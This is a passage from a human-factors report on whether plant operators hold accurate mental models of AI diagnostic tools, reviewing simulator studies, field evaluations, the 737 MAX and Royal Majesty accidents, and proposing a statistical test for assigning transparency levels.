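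| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 undergraduates | More accurate and faster decisions |

One possible explanation for this pattern is that transparency helps when operators can take in the information without neglecting something else. The navigators and the students had little to do besides judging the system. The crews in the component experiments were busier, but much of the information was beside the equipment they were already watching. The aviators and the start-up crews had to divide their attention. No single experiment has tested this explanation, and the studies differ in many other ways. For example, the aviators performed abstract computer tasks and were not in a flight simulator.

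Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the automation's state and reasons only in certain phases or on request. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea. They let people controlling uninhabited vehicles choose how much information they saw, and found that their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. Providing information on request might still reduce workload, but an operator has to suspect a problem before asking for it, and on a debris night at pump B, the operator who most needs the tool's reasons may not suspect one.

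### Whether more automation weakens operators' ability to take over

Endsley has long argued that as a system becomes more automated and more reliable, its operators become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over when they must. Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum". Operators become less engaged because they have less to do, they check less because the system is usually right, and the displays often omit information they would need. Researchers call such operators "out of the loop".

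Christopher Wickens makes a related claim, called the "lumberjack effect", that more automation improves routine performance but makes the consequences of failure worse, as a taller tree falls harder. Endsley expects AI to make this problem worse because it can handle more situations than older automation, so operators may intervene less often, and because its workings are harder to understand. Operators would normally compensate for poor awareness by looking for more information, but they are bad at recognising when their awareness is poor.

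Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these predictions hold for professionals in realistic settings. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues had found the predicted pattern across 18 experiments, but Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of these used anyone other than students, and the results of those four hardly support the pattern. Results from laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours may therefore exaggerate what happens to a trained crew.

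Their own evidence comes mainly from reanalysing four nuclear simulator studies:

- **Procedures at the French utility EDF, 2002:** more automated procedures made routine work more efficient. They had no significant effect on performance after a failure, on situation awareness or on workload.
- **Procedures at HAMMLAB, 2002:** situation awareness improved as the automation of procedures increased, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts.
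- **The start-up agent at HAMMLAB, 2009:** the researchers searched for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which operators had stayed in it. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline was absent.
- **Six scenarios at HAMMLAB, 1998:** they tried to calculate how automated each scenario was. Depending on the formula, they could produce almost any ranking.

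The findings are a good reason not to treat the conundrum as a law, but they do not refute it. The EDF study was small, and the slides describe its participants in one place as licensed operators and in another as mostly engineers. Participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. Such an experiment could easily miss a real effect. The improvement in situation awareness at HAMMLAB was at the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05), although a test for a steady trend gave a large effect (η² = 0.30).

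The 2009 result is also less clear than it looks. Johnsen reprints slides that appear to describe the same study, and according to them, crews detected fewer problems when they had the agent than when they did not. Operators can apparently become worse at noticing problems without meeting the researchers' criteria for being out of the loop. Endsley predicts this milder decline too, arguing that operators will miss critical information even before they have to take over.

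Evidence about how operators take over when automation fails is especially scarce. Jamieson and Skraaning compare the two procedure experiments with the four that did not use students. Only two of the six measured how people performed the main task after the automation failed, one with air traffic controllers and the other at EDF. Neither found that more automation made performance worse. Two null results don't settle whether it does, and they give a plant owner little basis for predicting how much worse its operators would perform with a more automated system.

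Part of the disagreement is about what "more automation" means. Jamieson and Skraaning object to ranking systems on a single scale, and their objection is supported by the fact that they could not rank six scenarios consistently. They also cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which describes how several airlines gave up rigid levels of automation because pilots combine features in ways that no simple ranking captures. Endsley uses the phrase more broadly, to mean automation that covers more functions, runs for longer or carries out longer sequences of tasks. The conundrum could therefore be true of some of these changes even if a single scale is useless.

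Reliability is harder to study than the amount of automation. Endsley's argument implies that operators are least prepared for a failure when the tool has worked well for a long time. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and researchers usually introduce a failure within hours. None of these experiments reproduces years of good performance before the first serious error.

Skraaning (2024) describes a newer programme at Halden, the Norwegian town where HAMMLAB is based, that tests operators individually on failures of automation. The automation may hide a fault in the plant, keep pursuing a goal that a fault has made inappropriate, or fail to detect its own limits, as the tool at pump B does on debris nights. One aim is to find ways to help operators handle such failures. Because the programme tests operators individually, it cannot show whether a colleague would have caught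 the error.

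## Evidence from working plants and accidents

Studies of real work could show how people use a tool when, unlike crews in a simulator, they have no reason to expect a failure. But few owners would let researchers introduce errors into a running plant. The studies below used stored images, exported data or demonstrations rather than live work.

### Circuit-board inspection at Siemens

The strongest of these studies is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), a randomised experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The researchers recruited 56 workers, then excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The 48 workers they analysed had an average of 13.8 years' experience.

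Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, of which 28 showed a defect such as a missing component. An AI model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the defect might be.

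| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected, so someone who approves everything scores 50%. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone (95.6%). Both groups took about five seconds per board.

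The published percentages also imply how many mistakes of each kind people made. They fit groups of 22 workers without heatmaps and 26 with them, and an AI that misjudged five of the 200 boards. If those figures are right, the workers without heatmaps together accepted 15 wrong outputs and rejected about 280 correct ones. The AI had flagged at least 96 of the 111 defects they missed. Under-reliance therefore caused far more errors than over-reliance in this group, even though the workers were experienced and knew the products. The workers with heatmaps accepted four wrong outputs and rejected about 70 correct ones.

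Heatmaps probably worked so well because workers could look at the highlighted spot and easily see whether a component was missing. The operator at pump B could not check a highlighted pressure trend this way, because clogged screens and a broken diffuser produce trends that look alike.

The experiment measured performance but didn't test whether workers could predict which boards the AI would get wrong. Those with heatmaps may have understood the AI better, or they may only have found defects more easily. The figures for wrong outputs come from only five boards, and 14% of the boards were defective, which is more than workers normally see.

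A second experiment by the same team gave a less favourable result. It tested 113 radiologists on 50 chest X-rays, with a less accurate AI (82.2%). Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, and radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct outputs (82.1% against 72.4%). But they overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). This result looks more like those of the laboratory experiments in which explanations made people accept more of the AI's outputs, whether right or wrong.

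Other research also suggests that the Siemens result may not hold for every inspection task. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of such image explanations, found that they can improve performance but quite often have no effect or even worsen it. In simulated inspections of chocolate bars, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* found that highlights made people faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and the highlights were.

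### Opinions of VIPER in the nuclear industry

Idaho National Laboratory has collected feedback in several stages on VIPER, its tool for diagnosing faults in circulating water systems. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues showed a reduced version at a conference on nuclear instrumentation and surveyed 32 attendees (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, 2023).

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
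|---|---|---|---|
| The tool shows enough information to trust its recommendation | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| The chart of influential readings makes me comfortable with the recommendation | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| I would be comfortable making decisions without fully understanding the algorithm | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| I would trust the tool over my own conclusion if they differed | 7 | 16 | 9 |

Nearly everyone said the display justified trust, but fewer than a quarter said they would follow the tool when they disagreed with it. A plant that asked only whether the display justified trust would have a poor idea of how people might use the tool. The answers about following the tool are also people's predictions of their own behaviour, and most of them were not responsible for a pump.

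The information that reassured 27 people included the model's confidence, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. In a separate test, the researchers trained several models to predict a pump motor's temperature, then gave them data from outside their training range. One model produced ranges that should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time, but they did so in 43% of the cases closest to the training data and 4% of the most distant ones. The researchers therefore want the tool to warn users when current readings differ from its training data. If debris nights were rare in that data, such a warning could alert an operator at pump B that the tool may have crossed its error boundary.

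The laboratory then demonstrated VIPER to staff of the utility PSEG at a booth during an innovation fair in the company's training centre (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*). Employees watched a demonstration of two to five minutes but did not use the tool themselves. They answered up to four questions, and between 14 and 24 people answered each one.

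In 17 of 22 comments on whether the display contained anything unnecessary, respondents said it did not. Several people wanted more information, such as normal limits for each reading or an estimate of the time to failure. At least three control room operators gave detailed feedback. Three remarks alluded to a fear that AI would take people's jobs, a reason for distrust that explaining a diagnosis would not remove.

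The most thorough of the VIPER studies had seven participants, all with some experience of nuclear maintenance or its software. In remote sessions of 30 to 60 minutes, they spent ten minutes exploring the display and thinking aloud while a researcher operated it on their instructions. They then worked through a case of fouling in the cooling system and answered questions about the design. Six of the seven correctly stated the tool's diagnosis when asked. On average, they rated the display 5.2 out of 7 for ease of use.

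Operators need to read a diagnosis correctly, but doing so doesn't show that they know when to doubt it. Most participants also said they used the table of influential readings to verify the diagnosis, and Walker and colleagues took this as a sign that the table was working as intended. That is worrying because the table shows only which readings affected the model's answer, and operators could mistake it for independent evidence that the answer is right.

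None of these studies tested whether people would accept a wrong diagnosis. When the researchers asked employees at the fair which experiment to run next, seven chose one on trust and five chose one on whether the diagnosis improved decisions. Some employees suggested that users make their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's, so that trust would grow as the two matched. This would be sound only if someone also established the true fault, because the operator and the tool can agree and both be wrong.

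### Explained alerts at a coal-fired power station

Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, studied alerts about unusual conditions at Boxberg, a German power station run by LEAG. Their AI model was trained on data from normal operation and raised an alert when sensor readings departed from the normal pattern. A dashboard showed similar past events, the sensors that contributed most to the alert, and any related alarms. It also compared each sensor's actual trend with the model's expected trend.

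In September 2023 the researchers demonstrated the dashboard to operators at a routine training session and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. They ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to operators who had worked at the plant for about 40 years. The five rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All of them gave their highest rating to the chart of contributing sensors, because it would show them where to send a colleague to look.

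These ratings are opinions about a demonstration. The dashboard ran on exported data, so no operator had used it during a shift or had to decide whether a particular alert was real. The features operators liked may also mislead them. For example, the "expected" trend comes from the same model that raised the alert. If the model predicts normal behaviour poorly for an unfamiliar grade of coal, the expected trend will be wrong too, but the comparison will look just as convincing.

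Showing similar past events could do more to improve operators' understanding. The operators thought this would be especially useful when someone had already investigated the earlier events. Field staff keep a logbook of repairs, and if the display included those entries, the operator at pump B could see that the last ten alerts of this kind came on nights with debris and that nobody found a broken diffuser.

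The operators agreed that the AI should only raise alerts and never act on them. They worried most about a button for confirming or rejecting alerts, whose responses the developers hoped to use for retraining. They feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject every alert and teach the model to stop reporting real problems. If that happened, one person's under-reliance would deprive the whole crew of correct alerts. The crew might then rely too much on the tool without knowing why its alerts had stopped.

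### Lessons from the EXPLAIN project

The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025 and covered eight industrial cases, including pulp production, mining and electronics. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, collects what the partners learned from interviews and prototypes. These lessons come from design work, not controlled experiments, but they concern the kind of operators this report is about.

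Designers regard an AI model and the software that explains it as separate things, but operators often do not. This matters because either one can fail alone. Suppose the pump tool correctly diagnoses a cracked diffuser, but the explanation software wrongly gives bearing temperature as the reason. An operator who thinks of them as one system may reject the diagnosis because the reason makes no sense. A sensible explanation may also lead the operator to accept a false alarm. An assessor therefore has to ask about the diagnosis and the explanation separately, and should not assume that the operator knows there are two programs.

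The partners also found that common explanation methods rely on correlations, while operators think about cause and effect. For example, a chart may accurately show that motor current contributed strongly to an alert. An operator may then conclude that the motor caused the problem, when the current changed only because the flow did.

Operators differed in how well they understood the "uncertainty band", the shaded area around a forecast that shows how far it might be wrong. The guidebook's recommendation to communicate uncertainty clearly is still reasonable, but a plant would have to check that its operators read the band correctly. Some people were confused when the prototype drew past trends over current data. Some users also believed that machine learning could outperform them because it uses more data. That belief could encourage them to rely too much on the tool in cases like pump B,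 where it lacks the one reading that matters.

The project had trouble testing any of this. Experienced operators were hard to recruit and often had heavy workloads, and those who took part tended to talk about the process rather than the AI's output. In pulp production, the effect of a change may also take hours to appear, so operators get slow feedback on whether a forecast was right.

ITEA, the research programme behind the project, reports that four of its prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher and that one partner has put a vibration-monitoring tool on the market. Records from such products could eventually provide much better evidence than interviews if someone notes which alerts were correct.

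### Ignored alerts and general surveys

Counts of ignored alerts are a poor measure of under-reliance unless we also know whether the alerts were true and whether the operator had already acted. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 real alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers responded to fewer alerts at centres with more false ones, which could suggest growing distrust, but the researchers found no evidence that those controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Ignoring an alert can therefore be a sign of a good mental model or good situation awareness.

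Workload can also explain ignored alerts. The UK's Health and Safety Executive investigated the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven and found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. Nobody could have assessed them all, however well they understood the alarm system.

Large surveys of trust in AI tend to cover employees in general. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Most of these employees were probably using chatbots for office tasks, where mistakes do less harm and procedures rarely require a second check. The figures therefore do not show how a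 plant's operators behave, but they are a reason for plants to test their own staff.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Accident reports describe failures that no experiment could ethically reproduce. The first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes is the clearest case of operators with no mental model of an automatic system, because nobody had told the pilots it existed.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing placed them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was active when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. If the pilot corrected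 the movement and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. According to the final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020), Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved its request to remove MCAS from the manual. In line with the "seeing-through" approach to automation, Boeing reasoned that pilots did not need to know about the software. It assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already knew, and switch off the electric motor that moves the tail.

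Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing's later simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the failed sensor behind it, so they left out the other warnings that the sensor would set off.

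On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, while the pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes and MCAS, an automated flight-control system, kept pushing the nose down. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

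Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the missing guidance on MCAS among several contributing factors. Others included faulty maintenance and the lack of a working alert for disagreement between this aircraft's two sensors.

A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They did not know about MCAS either, but they had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and they eventually switched off the electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. A general procedure can save people who do not understand what has gone wrong. However, the crew's entry in the aircraft's log did not mention the shaking column or the procedure they had used, so the next crew did not learn about either from the log.

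After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off. The crew switched off the electric motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail with the hand wheel. According to flight data, they then restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

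Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, focuses on MCAS, and the NTSB objected that it didn't adequately cover the crew's performance, including the high engine power that made the aircraft so fast. The crew apparently knew what to do first but not that speed could make the next step impossible. Their understanding might count as a coarse mental model on the Sandia scale.

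A written test based on the aircraft's manual would not have exposed the problem before the Lion Air crash, because the manual left out MCAS. Pilots could have answered every question correctly without knowing about the system. The same could happen at pump B if the vendor never disclosed that the tool ignores the intake screens. Before the FAA let the aircraft return to service in 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and act only once per event, and it required simulator training for pilots.

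### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* knew how to use their navigation system day to day, but they were wrong about how it would fail. In June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind and current.

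According to the NTSB's 1997 report, the receiver sounded a brief alarm and then showed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on its display. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position as if it were a satellite fix. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took each position from the same receiver, so their checks could not reveal its error. An alarm for position errors compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot calculated from speed and heading. Once the receiver was also using speed and heading, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. Anyone who relied on the alarm wrongly assumed that it was still an independent check.

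The officers also missed evidence from outside the system. They did not properly compare the position it gave with the one from a separate radio navigation receiver on the bridge. The second officer failed to see an expected buoy but told the captain that he had seen it, and did not act when lookouts reported unexpected lights and shallow-looking water. The officers said they would have understood the letters "DR" if they had noticed them, so they might have answered every question correctly in a test on the display they overlooked.

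The NTSB included the officers' over-reliance on the automation in the probable cause, along with poor training, the system's design and the second officer's failure to respond to warning signs. Plant operators can make the same mistake by checking a diagnosis against a second screen that takes its data from the same sensor.

### Drivers and Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed a long investigation of it in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 that were relevant and had enough data to classify:

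- In 211, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, it had been visible for at least five seconds. The regulator concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It criticised Tesla for combining a permissive system with weak checks on drivers' attention, and thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to expect too much.

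Crash data show what drivers did but give only indirect evidence of what they believed. A driver who does not react to a stopped lorry for five seconds may have a wrong mental model and expect the car to brake, or may know that it might not brake and be looking at a phone. The 111 cases of unintentional switching look more like mode confusion, since those drivers may have thought the car was still steering. These problems need different remedies, but the crash categories do not fully separate them.

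The numbers also do not measure how dangerous Autopilot was per mile, because NHTSA studied crashes without a matching count of uneventful journeys on similar roads. Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, so many less severe crashes were missing too.

### A missing model, a wrong model or a failure to monitor

These accidents involve three problems that an assessor would need different tests to find.

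| Problem | Clearest example | Equivalent at pump B | What could reveal it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mental model | Lion Air pilots and MCAS | The operator does not know that the tool can start the spare pump by itself | An independent list of everything the system can do, compared with what operators describe unprompted |
| Wrong mental model | *Royal Majesty* officers who relied on the position alarm | The operator thinks the tool checks the intake screens | Predictions about cases in which the belief gives the wrong answer |
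| Failure to monitor | Drivers who did not watch the road | The operator knows about debris but does not look at the river | Observation of long, uneventful periods of work |

The same person can have more than one of these problems, and one can cause another. Operators who wrongly believe that an alarm will warn them of any error see little point in watching the display closely. Better training might improve their monitoring. Training would do little for operators who know the tool's weaknesses but are tired or busy. They may need fewer other duties or a more noticeable warning.

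Accident reports can show how operators misunderstood a tool, but they are less useful for measuring how common such misunderstandings are. Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the two letters on a display that mattered from the hundreds of things an officer could have looked at. They also rarely examine crews who held the same false beliefs but arrived safely. Before October 2018, pilots flew the 737 MAX without knowing about MCAS, and on most flights they had no reason to suspect a gap in their knowledge. A long record of safe operation is therefore weak evidence that operators understand a tool, unless it includes occasions when the tool was wrong and the operators noticed.

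## How an assessment could assign a level

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for assigning a transparency level by testing operators. The procedure below is a proposal for the tool at pump B, with invented thresholds and test results. Only the steps and figures attributed to a named source come from published work.

### The task, the operators and the cases

The assessor first writes down the target task, as the Sandia scale requires. In this example, the task is deciding whether to stop pump B when the tool reports a diffuser fault or clogged screens. The assessor also records the tool's version and the names of the ten operators who will use it. All ten take the test, because a sample might miss an operator with a dangerous misconception.

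Suitable cases are scarce. If the tool makes 100 diagnoses a year and gets four wrong, the plant would need seven and a half years to collect 30 errors. The vendor will probably have retrained the tool by then, and the current version may get the old cases right. The assessor therefore runs the current version on old readings and adds simulated ones, until there are enough cases of each kind:

- 15 false diffuser alarms caused by debris, five of them on dry days when a dam upstream released it
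- 15 broken diffusers that the tool reports as clogged screens
- 60 correct diagnoses.

The tool may only rarely report a broken diffuser as a clogged screen, but when it does, an operator could wreck the pump by believing it. The assessment includes dry days to catch operators who have learned to distrust the tool when it rains. It also needs cases where the diagnosis is correct, because otherwise an operator who doubted everything would get full marks.

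Some of the tool's errors may leave no sign that an operator could see. The assessor should leave these errors out of the score and report them to the plant. The tool is right on one debris night in five, and the assessor should not count it as a mistake if an operator doubts the tool on one of those nights.

### Predictions and reasons

Before showing any cases, the assessor asks each operator privately to describe when the tool fails, because the cases give hints. For each case, the operator sees the readings and predicts the tool's diagnosis. The assessor then reveals the diagnosis, and the operator says how likely it is to be right and whether they would act on it without checking. A "miss" is a wrong diagnosis that the operator would act on without checking.

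After the last case, the assessor returns to a few of the cases and asks the operator for reasons. If an operator says they doubted a diagnosis because the night was wet, the assessor asks what the tool would report on a wet night with clean screens. An operator who understands the debris problem will expect a correct diagnosis, while one who has wrongly learned that wet nights cause false alarms will expect another false alarm.

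A third of the diagnoses in the test are wrong and operators have nothing else to do, so the test shows what they know when they are most attentive. The assessor still has to find out whether they use that knowledge on a busy shift.

### Checking and overriding in a simulator

The crew works an ordinary session in a full-scope simulator without knowing when the tool will be wrong. In one scenario, the tool reports a diffuser fault with 87% confidence while the crew is dealing with a failed valve elsewhere. The assessor records whether anyone checks the screens and whether the crew stops the pump. Before the session, somebody must confirm that the tool makes the same errors on simulated readings as on real ones, because a simulated pump's signals may be unrealistically clean.

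Nuclear regulators already use tests of this general kind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its expectations in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* (O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger, 2012). The guide describes "integrated system validation" as performance-based tests of whether hardware, software and people together support safe operation. The NRC's latest guidelines on control-room interfaces (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still refer reviewers to this revision.

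The NRC expects that the people who run the validation were never on the design team, though they may work for the same organisation. The participants should represent the plant's staff, so they should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The company must not pick crews because they are good. It must test different staffing levels, including the minimum, and decide in advance which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result.

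An earlier NRC report, NUREG/CR-6393 (1997), advises against assigning test scenarios to crews at random, because chance evens out differences only when there are many crews. Each crew should get a similar range of scenarios, and easy ones should not always come first. Participants should train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. The report also warns that a test may lack the conflict between production and safety that exists in a working plant. At pump B, checking the screens may delay a decision that affects output, whereas a crew in a simulator loses no output by waiting.

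An assessor at pump B could adopt nearly all of this advice. But control-room validation evaluates a design, and its measures cover plant performance, the crew's tasks, situation awareness, workload and physical factors such as whether people can reach the controls. They do not include how well operators predict the automation's errors, so a crew could pass without knowing about debris.

Trust ratings cannot fill this gap. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, had people act as reactor operators with automation that either waited for their consent or acted unless they objected. Some responses were faster with the second, higher level of automation, but overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

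Simulator sessions take too long to provide many cases. A crew that rejects the tool's wrong advice in all five scenarios could still have a 45% chance of accepting wrong advice in a sixth. The sessions can show when operators fail to use what they know, but most of the statistical evidence has to come from the shorter prediction test.

### How many errors are enough

Suppose an operator misses each error with probability p. If the cases are independent, the chance of missing none of n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

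p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an operator misses none of the errors in the assessment, the upper bound on their true miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of error cases. An operator with a higher miss rate would miss at least one error in more than 95% of such assessments.

| Error cases, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Missed errors at that rate, if the tool makes four errors a year |
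|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | One every 2.5 years |
| 59 | 5% | One every 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | One every 25 years |

A perfect score on 30 errors is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The evidence is weaker still for each kind of error, since 15 cases without a miss give an upper bound of 18% on the miss rate. The 299-error test would take each operator about 30 hours, at two minutes a case and with two correct diagnoses for every error. If a single missed error could cause a serious accident, the plant would do better to add an independent gauge or an automatic safeguard than to try to prove that its operators almost never miss one.

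Demanding a perfect score can also be unfair. An operator whose true miss rate is only 2% would fail the 30-error test 45% of the time. The plant could instead use 46 errors and allow one miss. This also gives a bound of about 10%, but the same operator would fail only 23% of the time. The plant must choose the rule before the test, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until everyone passes.

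A plant might hope to save time by pooling its operators' answers. Ten operators with 30 errors each give 300 answers, apparently enough for the 1% bound. But answers from one operator are not independent, because the same belief lies behind many of them. Someone who thinks the tool can see the intake screens will probably get every debris case wrong, and the tenth wrong answer reveals little that the first did not. Survey statisticians use a standard approximation for this problem:

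effective number of answers = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of answers, m is the number from each operator, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same operator. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 answers provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 7%. If nobody misses an error, the assessor cannot estimate ρ from the answers and has to assume a value.

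Researchers face the same problem. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people each complete eight face-matching trials and analysed the results with mixed-effects models, which allow for consistent differences between people. This improves the estimate of the average, but a plant also has to assess each operator separately.

Suppose nine operators at pump B miss none of the tool's errors, and the tenth misses all five false alarms on dry days. The tenth operator believes that only rain makes the tool unreliable, and would stop a healthy pump every time the dam released debris in dry weather. The group's excellent average, 5 missed out of 300 errors, or 1.7%, would not reveal this mistake, and the other nine operators are not on shift with the tenth to correct it.

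### Assigning and reporting the level

The evidence for each level could be as follows. The thresholds are proposals, and a plant should adjust them according to how serious an error would be.

| Level | Proposed evidence for each operator |
|---|---|
| 1. Black box | Nobody has tested the operator, or the operator spots errors no better than someone who knows only the tool's overall success rate |
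| 2. Coarse mental model | The operator does better than that and names a real condition in which the tool fails, but does not meet level 3 |
| 3. Useful mental model | The operator misses none of 30 errors, wrongly doubts no more than a tenth of the correct diagnoses, gives sound reasons, and checks the tool's advice in the simulator |
| 4. Accurate mental model | The operator meets level 3, misses none of 59 errors, including some in conditions that training did not cover, and predicts how altered readings would change the diagnosis |

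Unlike the published scale, this version requires a test result for any level above 1. The evidence also concerns only what operators understand, so the plant should report surprises and access to the tool's mechanism on separate lines:

| Line in the record | Invented result for pump B |
|---|---|
| Target task | Deciding whether to stop the pump when the tool reports a diffuser fault or clogged screens |
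| Covers | The current version of the tool, the current sensors and the ten operators tested |
| Understanding | Nine operators at level 3 and one at level 2, who missed all five dry-day alarms |
| Surprises | Over six months, 2 of 40 inspected diagnoses contradicted what the operator had expected; nobody inspected another ten |
| Access | The vendor keeps the weights secret, but the plant can rerun the tool on altered readings |

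To record surprises, operators should write down what they expect before anyone inspects the pump, because afterwards they may decide that they had known the result all along. The record must also include the diagnoses that nobody checked.

If the plant needs a single level for the tool, it should use the lowest level among the operators who may act on the tool's advice without consulting a colleague. Here that is level 2, even though nine of the ten operators did better. The plant can raise the level by training the tenth operator and testing them on new cases. Until then, it could require that operator to ask a colleague before stopping the pump.

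### When a level lapses

An update to the tool is the clearest reason to withdraw a level. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor's mental model, which was right for the old version, is now dangerous because it leads the doctor to trust the system on these patients.

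The same researchers measure how much of a user's experience an update preserves:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The pair of hospital-mortality programs described earlier has a compatibility of 0.40, the lowest of six pairs that the researchers tested on reoffending, unpaid loans and hospital deaths. The highest was 0.76, so even in that pair the new program, though better overall, failed on about a quarter of the cases that the old one had got right. Updates to a mature tool might introduce fewer such errors, because the old programs in these tests had learned from only 200 examples and were weak.

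Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The weight λ sets how strongly the developer discourages new errors. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate weight could make updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but that pushing compatibility further could reduce performance more. Buyers of an industrial tool could ask for updates trained with a moderate weight.

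Later work tried to tailor updates to individual users. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) report in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users. But personal versions would suit a control room badly, because two operators could get different diagnoses from the same readings, and what one told the other at shift handover might no longer be true.

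Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and reports rates above 60% for some updates and tasks. The rates were higher when the update brought only a small improvement. Some of the highest rates were for summaries, where a slight fall in score can count as a flip, so not every flip is a serious mistake. The paper's training method reduced negative flips while keeping most of the improvement.

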